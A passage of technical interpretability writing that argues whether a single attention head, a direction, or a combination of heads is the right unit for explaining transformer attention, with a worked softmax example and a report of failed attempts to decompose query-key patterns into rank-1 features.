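It is unclear whether rank 1 is the natural size for an output. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their 100,000 features by which heads each feature used, and found a smooth range of group sizes. They had expected many small groups for word-to-word rules and a few large ones for copying. A rule for moving information may therefore involve one direction, a few or very many, with no obvious cutoff between them.

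### Where the head remains a unit

These results suggest that a single head can be too large or too small a unit of explanation. L9H6 responds to names, actions and the start of the text along separate directions, while induction for "you" takes two heads. A direction or a combination of heads is often a better unit for describing the information that heads move, because their outputs add up and we can divide the sum in any way.

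Attention weights don't divide into a separate pattern for each feature, because a head adds the features' contributions to each score before applying the softmax. Suppose 100 tokens start with equal scores, and two features each raise the same token's score by 2.3. Either feature alone would give that token a weight of 0.09, but together they give it 0.50.

This may be why attempts to split the QK side have gone badly. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features of rank 1, summing their scores before the softmax, as a real head does. They couldn't match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features. However many features they added, all but about 1,000 induction features contributed almost nothing. They suspect that features of rank 1 are too simple for the task and have moved on to features of higher rank. Until something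 like that works, the head is the smallest part of a model for which we can say where the attention goes.
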